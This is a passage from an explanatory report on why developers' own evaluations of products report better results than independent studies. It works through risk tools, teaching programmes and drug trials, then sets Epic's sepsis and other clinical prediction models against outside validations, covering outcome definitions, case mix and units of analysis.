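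Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of the three tools, replied in *Allegiance or Fidelity?* (2010). They added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples, switched to the AUROC, and found about the same accuracy whether or not a designer was among the authors. They did not run a statistical test of the difference. Guy also found no gap in a master's thesis supervised by designers of other well-known tools. Guy inferred this from the overlap between the two groups' confidence intervals, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

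The largest comparison, from 2013, covers nine tools for predicting violence, 104 samples and 30,165 people. It uses the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The clot alarm, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would have a ratio of 36. The violence tools had a ratio of 6.22 in designers' studies (interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent ones (2.45 to 3.88).

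Doubling the odds ratio does not double a tool's accuracy. If a tool wrongly flags half of the people who do not reoffend, a ratio of 6.22 means it correctly flags 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means it correctly flags 75%. The difference is still substantial when the result can decide whether someone stays locked up.

Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the two groups did not study the same mix of tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 37 tested three tools that appear in none of the designers' samples. Of these 37, 21 tested the Psychopathy Checklist, whose author meant it to measure personality, not to predict violence. Some of the gap may therefore be a gap between tools. The reviewers could not check this tool by tool, because no tool had more than three designers' samples. They could only compare broader groups:

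| Studies compared | Diagnostic odds ratio, designer among the authors | Diagnostic odds ratio, independent | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| All, with translators of a tool counted as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
| Tools that calculate risk by a formula | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Tools that guide a clinician's judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
| Journal articles only | 6.13 | 3.09 | 0.04 |

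A gap with a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. The designers' figure is higher in every row, but several of the gaps could easily be due to chance.

Two further checks weaken the result. The ratios in the table count people rated medium-risk as flagged. When the reviewers grouped them with the low-risk people instead, they found no clear gap (p = 0.31). When they adjusted for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.08. This second check is less damaging than it looks, because the estimated gap grew from 0.83 to 1.02 on the reviewers' logarithmic scale and only became less certain. Twelve samples are too few to establish whether there is a gap.

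The finding about disclosure is firmer. In 25 of the 83 studies, a designer or translator of the tool was among the authors. None of the 25 carried a statement saying so, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such statements. Some authors may have told the journal, which then did not print it, but readers would still have had to recognise the names to know of the connection.

### Teaching programmes

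Comparing studies of the same product keeps differences between products from distorting the result. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) does this with studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive in which the US Department of Education reviews research on teaching programmes. Within the same programme, effect sizes were 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. If independent researchers found an effect size of 0.20, the developer's study would typically report 0.34. Experts had already selected these studies for quality, so official approval does not remove the developer effect.

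The figure is based on a fairly small number of studies. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described a 2019 draft of the research, which covered 73 developers' studies and 96 independent ones. Only 18 programmes had both kinds, and within those the draft put the gap at 80%, not 70%. Wolf often had to contact researchers to learn who had paid for a study. If some developers' studies were still counted as independent, the true gap would be larger than 70%.

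Independent trials in education can find very small effects. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, found an average effect size of only 0.06 in 141 large trials that public funders in England and the United States had commissioned. We can't attribute the whole gap between 0.06 and a developer's 0.34 to authorship, because these trials also differ from developers' studies in size and often in the tests they use.

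### Drugs, devices and AI

Drug companies have been testing their own products for longer than AI developers have. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a product works (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. They were no worse on most standard checks of trial quality and were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment from participants or researchers). A reader using a checklist of good methods would therefore not have spotted these differences.

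A ratio of 1.27 is smaller than the 2.3 and 2.7 for decision support, partly because a high starting rate limits how large a ratio can be. Among the most-cited industry-sponsored trials without an industry author, 78.8% favoured the sponsor, and no other group could beat that rate by a factor of more than 1.27, since no rate can exceed 100%. Drug trials also face stricter registration rules than trials of hospital software did in the 1980s and 1990s, which may have made failures harder to hide.

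Ong et al. and Antonissen et al. counted how many studies of AI products are independent, but their counts do not show how much higher the vendors' results are. Outsiders have checked some products, such as Epic's model for predicting sepsis, against their makers' figures. However, an average ratio like the 1.7 for teaching programmes requires many products with both kinds of study, and many AI products have no independent study. Readers who want a ratio will mostly have to use one from these older fields. It will not be a close match, because both reviews of decision support left out software that analyses images, the largest group of medical AI products.

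### Do developers hide their failures?

How well the ratio carries over to AI depends on what causes the developer effect. One obvious cause is unpublished failures. An independent researcher with a government grant usually has to report results to the funder, even disappointing ones. A developer can call a failed trial a pilot and leave it unpublished, as Wolf suggested to The Hechinger Report.

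The decision support trials allow a rough estimate of how many failures developers would have had to withhold to explain their higher success rate. Suppose their systems were no better than the ones outsiders tested. If the true success rate were 28%, the outsiders' figure, developers would have needed about 275 trials to produce their 76 published successes, and would have had to withhold more than 150. That seems implausible for randomised trials in hospitals. If the true rate were 46%, the top of the interval around the outsiders' figure, they would have had to withhold about 45, which is conceivable over three decades. Unpublished trials could explain part of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results, but probably not all of it.

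Leaving out single outcomes is easier than hiding a whole trial. In *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, a commentary on the paper by Blair and colleagues, Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) suspect that this is an important cause of such effects. They cite research on medical trials in which about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and the missing ones were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Of the researchers who said they had reported every outcome, 32% had described one in their methods section that never appeared in the results.

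Lilienfeld and Jones also blame one-sided checking, as when the clot company's analyst looks for a network fault only after a bad week. But they note that journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't create the gap between developers' and outsiders' results by itself, because journals would turn down failures from both groups.

### Developers' own measures

A developer can also raise a result by writing the test. Suppose a vocabulary programme teaches 50 words and its developer tests pupils on those 50. The pupils will do far better than a control group that never saw the words, but may do no better on a standard reading test. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, a collection of research summaries, includes Cheung and Slavin's 2016 comparison of 645 studies. Effect sizes in those studies were roughly twice as large on measures the experimenters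 had made as on independent ones.

Wolf and Harbatkin later examined this in a larger part of the What Works Clearinghouse, covering 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by EdCentral, a website on education research. They too found larger effects when the people who wrote the test had a possible stake in the programme. These tests and independent ones also seem to measure mostly different things. A developer's test may therefore measure what the programme teaches fairly and precisely, but be of little use to a school that has to improve its pupils' results on other tests.

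Designers of violence risk tools, by contrast, can't write their own outcome measures. Two thirds of the samples in the 2013 comparison, from designers and independent researchers alike, used charges, arrests or convictions as the outcome. Self-made measures therefore can't explain much of the gap between the two groups' results.

AI vendors have some choice in how they measure performance. Suppose 200 patients have clots and a vendor's alarm flags 160 of them. Doctors scan everyone it flags and find all 160 clots, but they happen to scan only ten of the 40 patients it misses. If the vendor counts only confirmed clots, it will report that the alarm caught 160 of 170, a sensitivity of 94%. An outside team that scanned everyone would find the true figure, 80%.

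### Different patients and pupils

Developers may also study people who suit the product. In the 2013 comparison, designers measured only violent offences in 9 of their 12 samples, while independent researchers did so in 39 of 92. Independent researchers more often used the tools to predict offending in general, which several of the tools were not built to do.

Sometimes the selection happens during the study. Shanahan, a reading specialist quoted in The Hechinger Report, recalled a study that left struggling pupils out of the results if they had not finished the programme, while the control group kept its struggling pupils. For example, two groups might each have 100 pupils, of whom 20 struggle and average 50, while the other 80 average 70. If the programme has no effect, both groups should average 66. But if ten struggling pupils give up the programme and the developer drops them from the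 results, its group averages 67.8. With a standard deviation of 13, the programme would appear to have an effect size of 0.14, more than twice the average in the 141 large trials.

Even an honest choice of pupils can change an effect size. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (2026) that evaluations should report raw gains, because the standardised figure also depends on the test and the sample. A gain of four points is an effect size of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 10. If a developer studies only pupils of similar ability and the standard deviation is 6, the same gain becomes an effect size of 0.67, about 1.7 times as large.

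### Bias or fidelity

Developers have a more flattering explanation, fidelity, which Harris, Rice and Quinsey put in the title of their reply. Fidelity means using a product as its designers intended. The designers of a violence tool know what each item means, train the people who fill it in, and notice when somebody skips a step. The developers of a hospital system can adapt it to the ward and help staff when it breaks. On this view, designers' studies are right about what the product can do, and independent studies underrate it because outsiders use it badly.

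There is little evidence on what causes the gap. The 2013 reviewers found that training, agreement between raters and study design didn't explain it, but this was a weak test, because only 37 of the 104 samples came with a report that raters had been trained and only 56 with a figure for how well they agreed. Lilienfeld and Jones had suggested looking at tools that leave more to the user's judgement. If the gap were larger for these, it would probably arise while people use and score the tool; if not, it would more likely arise in analysis and reporting. In the table by type of tool, the designers' advantage was about 1.7-fold for tools that rely on judgement and 2.1-fold for those that use a formula, which seems to point to analysis and reporting. The 2013 reviewers instead suggested that careless use may harm formula tools more, because their instructions are stricter. Twelve designers'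 samples are too few to settle which explanation is right.

Some education studies gave the same pupils both a test made by the developer or researcher and an independent one. The teaching was the same for both, so fidelity cannot explain why gains were larger on the self-made test. Wolf and Harbatkin counted 67 studies with both kinds of test, and their analysis also suggests that fidelity does not explain the gap. These findings do not rule out fidelity as an explanation for the rest of the developer effect.

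The most direct evidence that allegiance alone can change scores on supposedly objective tools comes from an experiment on assessing the risk of violence. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard tools, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with effect sizes of up to 0.85. Because the files were the same, the difference came from the side they believed they were on. Developers are not hired witnesses, though, and the experiment does not show how much of the better results in their own studies is due to bias.

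Two kinds of trial could better separate these explanations, and a vendor who believes the fidelity explanation can arrange both. If developers registered their trials in advance, reported every outcome, and still got better results than outsiders, hidden failures and flexible analysis could hardly be the reason. If outsiders fully trained by the developers matched the developers' results, that would support the fidelity explanation.

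### What fidelity means for a buyer

The developer effect matters to a buyer even if fidelity explains it. If fidelity explains the whole gap in the decision support trials, the developers' 63% and the outsiders' 28% are both genuine. A hospital that buys the software without its developers should then expect something closer to 28%.

The size of the gap therefore matters to such a buyer whatever its cause, but the cause determines what the buyer can do about it. A hospital can, at least in principle, pay for the conditions of a developer's trial, including the training, the technical support, and someone to keep the data up to date, though these can be expensive. No spending will reproduce a result that came from hidden failures or a test the developer made itself. In about a fifth of the trials that Garg and colleagues collected, staff paid from research funds entered the data, and in 16%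 they put the printed advice into patients' charts. Few trials measured the effect on clinicians' workload, but in more than half of those that did, the system took more time and effort than paper. A buyer can ask the vendor who did this work in its study and who will do it once the hospital is using the product.

How much fidelity can explain also depends on the product. A violence tool needs a trained person to fill it in, and two people may fill it in differently. The clot alarm reads records automatically and always gives the same record the same score. If its AUROC on stored records is lower in an outsider's study than in the company's, poorly trained nurses cannot be the reason, but a difference in how the two hospitals keep their records can be. Fidelity is a serious explanation again when the study measures what doctors do after an alarm. Readers should therefore be less willing to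 accept poor fidelity as a defence of a vendor's claim about capability than of a claim about performance in use.

### Independent critics have allegiances too

All of these comparisons assume, perhaps wrongly, that the independent result is the more reliable one. In the reviews, "independent" means only that the authors did not develop the product. In the teaching studies, a developer was an inventor, a distributor, or an employee of either, so a rival publisher testing a competitor's programme would have counted as independent. An outsider who dislikes a tool, or who has built a career on exposing weak ones, can bias a study in the same ways a developer can, by choosing endpoints, dropping cases and leaving pleasing results unchecked. A neutral outsider may have set the product up badly. If independent studies underrate products for any of these reasons, a ratio like 1.7 overstates how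 much developers inflate their results.

The reviewers have interests too. The designers of two violence tools found no authorship effect in studies of their tools, and the thesis that also found none was written by a student of other designers. Wolf, who found a developer effect in education, worked full time evaluating teaching programmes and gains if schools value independent evaluation. Roshanov and colleagues disclosed that one of them had applied for a patent on decision support software, but still reported that developers' trials look better than outsiders'. These interests are a reason to read the independent side's methods as closely as the vendor's, though they don't show that any of the reviewers is wrong.

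Lilienfeld and Jones recommend putting both sides on the same team. Research on psychotherapy offers some support, since treatments showed smaller effects when the first and second authors differed more in their loyalties. The two sides should agree before the study on its design and on which results would count for or against the product. A believer and a sceptic in telepathy research once wrote such rules together. Lilienfeld and Jones doubt that this would be as easy with the Rorschach inkblot test, where even getting the two camps to talk might be hard.

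## Independent tests of a deployed product: Epic's prediction models

An average across many products, such as the 1.7 for teaching programmes, cannot explain why one vendor's figure differs from an outsider's. Repeated outside tests of a single vendor's tools can help. Epic Systems holds about 41% of the US hospital market for electronic patient records. It also offers its customers models that use those records to score each patient's risk of falling ill, returning to hospital or missing an appointment. A hospital that runs such a model stores the scores alongside what later happened to each patient, so its own researchers can compare the two without getting data from Epic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 such studies, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. Epic gives its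 own figures in short documents for customers, and outside researchers have made those figures public by quoting them.

### Version 1 of the sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague and doctors often miss them.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses a cut-off above which staff receive an alarm. Epic built the model from 405,000 hospital stays or visits at three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

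In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, which means that in a pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time. An AUROC of 0.83 would mean 83%, and guessing would get 50%. With the cut-off at 6, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and in 843 of them the patient had sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value), so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

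Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters and counted an alarm as correct if it came within six hours of sepsis. The model caught 14.7% of cases, 7.6% of its alarms were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

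### Why the two figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and of when it begins.

Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, the labels that hospitals attach to a stay to get paid. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and they don't bill for sepsis that staff fail to recognise. So if the model gave a low score to a patient whose sepsis the staff had missed, Epic counted that score as correct.

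Epic also timed the start of sepsis by when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Suppose a patient's organs begin to fail at 6 am, the model raises an alarm at 11 am, and a doctor orders antibiotics at noon. Epic's method would count the alarm as an hour early, even though it came five hours after the organs began to fail. In Singh's words, Epic's staff "developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians".

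Finally, antibiotic orders were among the model's predictors. A doctor who suspects sepsis often starts antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. The order then raises the score, so the model appears to predict sepsis that the doctor already suspected. A clot alarm that reads prescriptions for blood thinners would have the same kind of leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much such timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored version 1 three times. Only the cut-off time for counting a prediction changed:

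| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes predictions made after the patient was already known to be ill, so it doesn't show how well the model forecasts sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment for sepsis before the patient met the criteria. For those patients, the bottom row shows whether the model could have given clinicians new information. Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the data the model uses "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*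 (2024).

But the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates this effect. Less is known about a patient earlier in the stay, so any model would do worse. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of version 1's drop may therefore come from having less data. The scoring rule probably lowered version 1's AUROC as well. Each stay was judged by its highest score, and a patient with sepsis had only the hours before treatment to reach a high score, while most patients without sepsis had several days. This may be why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

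If the definition of sepsis explains the gap, outsiders who use billing or diagnosis codes should get Epic's result, and at least one group did. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a hospital study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's number was therefore reproducible, but it measured how well the model predicted billing codes for sepsis, when hospitals wanted to know how well it predicted sepsis in patients.

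### Epic's objections

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objections to the 2021 study. The company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic also pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's hospitals, in which the model was more accurate than the warning score in use there.

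The complaint about the cut-off does not affect the main result, because the AUROC covers all cut-offs. Kamran and colleagues also note that the hospital's cut-off of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The model did flag the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but it raised 6,971 alarms in all, or 38 for each of these patients. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team might accept that rate, but a busy ward probably would not.

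The objection about tuning was stronger. Version 1 came with fixed weights, and the Michigan team had not tested how well the model could perform if it were tuned to the hospital's own patients. Epic later made local tuning part of version 2.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues compared what Epic reported for each model with the average of the outside results. Here are the models for which both figures exist:

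| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average outside AUROC | Lowest and highest outside result | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one result only | 1 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 | 15 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 | 7 |
| Death in the coming months (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 | 3 |
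| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 | 2 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 | 11 |

Applying the same discount to all of Epic's figures would be wrong for most of these rows. The deterioration model did as well as Epic reported in seven studies covering more than 540,000 encounters, so lowering its figure by a tenth would have underrated it. Epic's figure for deaths in intensive care also held up in 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Patel and colleagues conclude that none of the models exceeded 0.79, but this applies only to models with enough studies to average. The intensive care model scored 0.89, and the model that predicts whether an emergency patient will need a bed scored 0.84 in its single outside test.

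In each row with an average, more than 90% of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average may not match the results at any one hospital. Seven hospitals in one network tested the deterioration model, and their results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

The sepsis row probably understates the model's performance somewhat. It combines three studies, two of them from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods, so many stays count twice. It omits Cull and colleagues' result of 0.83, perhaps because the reviewers excluded studies that focused on what happened after the alarms. They also excluded preprints. Patel and colleagues worry about the opposite error, since researchers may be less likely to publish poor results. But journals want papers by outsiders showing that a famous product falls short of its maker's claim, so it is hard to know whether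 the published studies make the model look better or worse than it is.

### Case mix

Part of a gap between two AUROCs can come from differences in case mix rather than from the model or its maker's honesty. Case mix is the make-up of the group of patients used to test a model, such as how old and how ill they are. It is easier for a model to tell healthy patients from dying ones than to tell very ill patients from each other.

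Suppose, as an extreme example, that a tool scores patients only on whether they have advanced cancer. Of 10,000 older people, 500 have it, and 100 of those die within a year. Another 100 die among the other 9,500. The tool gives the higher score to half of those who die and only 4% of those who survive, so its AUROC is 0.73. Among the 500 cancer patients alone, the same tool has an AUROC of 0.5, because they all get the same score.

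The same problem probably affects Epic's end-of-life index, but less severely. The index scored 0.82 among 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, 0.73 among 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer, and 0.71 among 871 cancer patients in hospital. The first group makes up 99% of the patients, but the reviewers' method gives studies nearly equal weight when their results differ a lot, so the average came out at 0.76. A hospital that wants to use the index on its older patients in general should compare Epic's 0.89 with 0.82. The gap is 0.07, about half the one in the table. The index may score higher than 0.82 among adults of all ages, because younger people include many of the easiest cases.

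A lower AUROC does not always make a tool less useful. With the same cut-off of 45, 38% of the flagged patients with metastatic cancer died within the year, compared with 22% of the flagged older adults, because deaths were much more common among the cancer patients overall.

The readmission model's gap nearly disappears when three of its seven outside results are excluded. Patel and colleagues had doubts about those three because the patients were unusual. They were people receiving antibiotics at home (AUROC 0.51), cancer patients (0.69) and patients in a Swiss hospital (0.69). The other four results come from general patients in US hospitals and average 0.73, the same as Epic reported.

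For version 1 of the sepsis model, case mix explains less of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of encounters) had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. But even the highest AUROC among the nine, 0.72, was below the bottom of Epic's range.

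### Version 2

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson said that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients and that outsiders had validated it at four health systems. This is a fair point about what Epic now sells, but it is less helpful to the more than 100 organisations still running version 1 in August 2025, when 95 were using version 2.

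Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model combines many small decision trees, and Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's organs are working markedly worse than before. Researchers infer that suspicion from an order for a culture (a laboratory test for germs) together with antibiotics. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model.

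Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. At each site they set the cut-off so that the model would flag 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerting predictions followed by sepsis within 4 hours | Sepsis cases excluded |
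|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 2% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 2% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 4% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 2% | 20.0% |

Epic's claimed AUROC range held up, with one site just below it, one within it and two above it. Epic had also been open about how often the alarms would be false. Dutta and colleagues, who ran their own test at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, report that Epic gave a positive predictive value of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity, and they found 20%. Their paper quotes Epic's AUROC as 0.84 to 0.88 rather than 0.83 to 0.86, so reports of Epic's claim differ slightly. Wong and colleagues got their figures from a video meeting with Epic's staff.

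Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3. With lactate tests, however, their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which fits poorly with their statement that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly.

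### What the new headline leaves out

Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, since they had no usable score. At Michigan, this excluded 30 of every 100 patients with sepsis. The model flagged 60% of the other 70, or 42, so its sensitivity for all 100 was 42% rather than 60%. The same calculation gives 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

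Excluding patients who arrive with sepsis is a defensible way to test the model, because no model could give much warning for them, and hospitals that follow Epic's advice will not act on their scores anyway. But a tool with a reported sensitivity of 60% will catch fewer than 60% of all the sepsis patients in a hospital.

All four health systems had also tuned the model to their own past patients before the test, so Wong and colleagues did not carry out an external validation in the strict sense. Their result is good evidence of what a hospital can expect if it tunes the model, but they acknowledge that it does not show how the model would do without tuning. Tuning takes some work. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 and had to match each of the model's inputs to its own records.

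After tuning, each hospital still has to choose its own cut-off. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's cut-off could miss many more cases than Emory does.

Comparing the 0.82 to 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would also exaggerate the improvement. The earlier Michigan study covered admitted patients, while the 2026 study also covered people who came to the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are plainly not developing sepsis, so they are easy to rank below the patients who are, which raises the score. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both versions on the same patients. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four systems, much better than its reputation, and version 2 beat it at every site. Version 2's advantage may come partly from tuning and partly from the new model,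 and the study could not separate the two.

### One patient or one prediction

The table's two shares of correct alarms are very different because they use different units of analysis. For the first share, researchers count each encounter once and check whether a patient the model flagged at any point later developed sepsis. For the second, they count each score, four an hour, and check whether sepsis followed within four hours.

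If a patient develops sepsis ten hours after arrival and scores above the cut-off the whole time, counting by encounter gives one correct alarm. Counting by prediction gives 40 scores above the cut-off, of which the last 16 are correct and the first 24 are false alarms, even though the patient did develop sepsis. A patient who stays above the cut-off for two days but never develops sepsis counts as one false alarm by encounter and 192 by prediction.

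Both methods are honest, but they suit different uses. The 13% to 26% is the relevant range for a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, which a nurse reviews once a day. If every high score makes a nurse's phone ring, the 2% to 4% is closer to the nurse's experience, and at that rate staff would soon stop answering. Hospitals usually silence repeated alarms for some hours. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alarms but left most of the remaining ones false.

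The AUROC also depends on whether it is calculated per hospitalisation or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalisation, within Epic's range, but 0.62 per prediction. The first figure suggests that tuning may matter less for the headline AUROC than Epic's reply implied, though the study covers a single health system.

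Tuttle and colleagues think the higher figure makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Using the whole stay probably made version 1 look worse at Michigan, where patients without sepsis stayed for days.

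For the lower figure, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. Each comparison included only patients still in the hospital at that hour, so the many who had gone home no longer made prediction easier. There were 24 false alarms for each correct one, compared with six when they counted by hospitalisation. When they simulated silencing alarms for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones.

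Neither 0.62 nor 0.86 is the model's true accuracy. Wong and colleagues also counted by prediction, using a different method and a tuned model, and found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Tuttle and colleagues had only 290 sepsis cases after the first 12 hours of a stay, so their estimates for later hours are imprecise. They concede that results like theirs depend on choices such as how far ahead to look, and that doctors may find them harder to interpret.

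### Three definitions of sepsis

Choosing an endpoint after seeing the data raises a result by exploiting chance. With sepsis, the choice of endpoint can move a result by a similar amount in a study so large that chance hardly matters. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently, with no alarms to staff, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. They scored the same predictions against three official definitions:

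| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reports on hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research; Epic's training of version 2 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% |

The definitions identify different patients. SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, together with organ failure. Adult Sepsis Event, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires a culture, several days of antibiotics and organ failure, so it excludes patients whose doctors soon decided they had no infection. Sepsis-3 has a looser infection requirement and identifies more than twice as many cases as SEP-1.

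The 95% intervals around the AUROCs extend at most about 0.01 either way, so the differences between the definitions are real. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but a larger share of alarms is correct under Sepsis-3, mainly because that definition counts more patients as having sepsis.

Case mix widens the range further. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under Adult Sepsis Event. A seller could truthfully report 0.94 and a critic 0.69 from the same predictions. Epic reported its results under Sepsis-3, which gives the middle figure, rather than under the most flattering definition.

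A reader comparing a vendor's AUROC with an independent one should check that both used the same definition of the outcome, the same kind of patients and the same unit of analysis. The 2021 Michigan team combined a public health definition of sepsis with one based on diagnosis codes and signs of illness, while Epic used billing codes. The gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's 0.83 is therefore not purely a measure of how much Epic overstated its result.

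### Whether patients did better

All these tests compare scores with diagnoses, so they cannot show a benefit such as fewer deaths. The alarms also affect the results once staff can see them. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, they can help make the alarm count as correct. Conversely, if the alarm leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition and the alarm counts as false, even though it helped the patient. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched to version 2, so the alarms probably added few sepsis cases in their study.

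Some researchers compare patients before and after a hospital turns a tool on. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after their hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues distrust this result because a campaign against sepsis makes staff look harder for it and find milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 sepsis cases a year, of whom 20 died. If staff now also record 50 mild cases, of whom two die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15% even though the hospital has saved no more lives.

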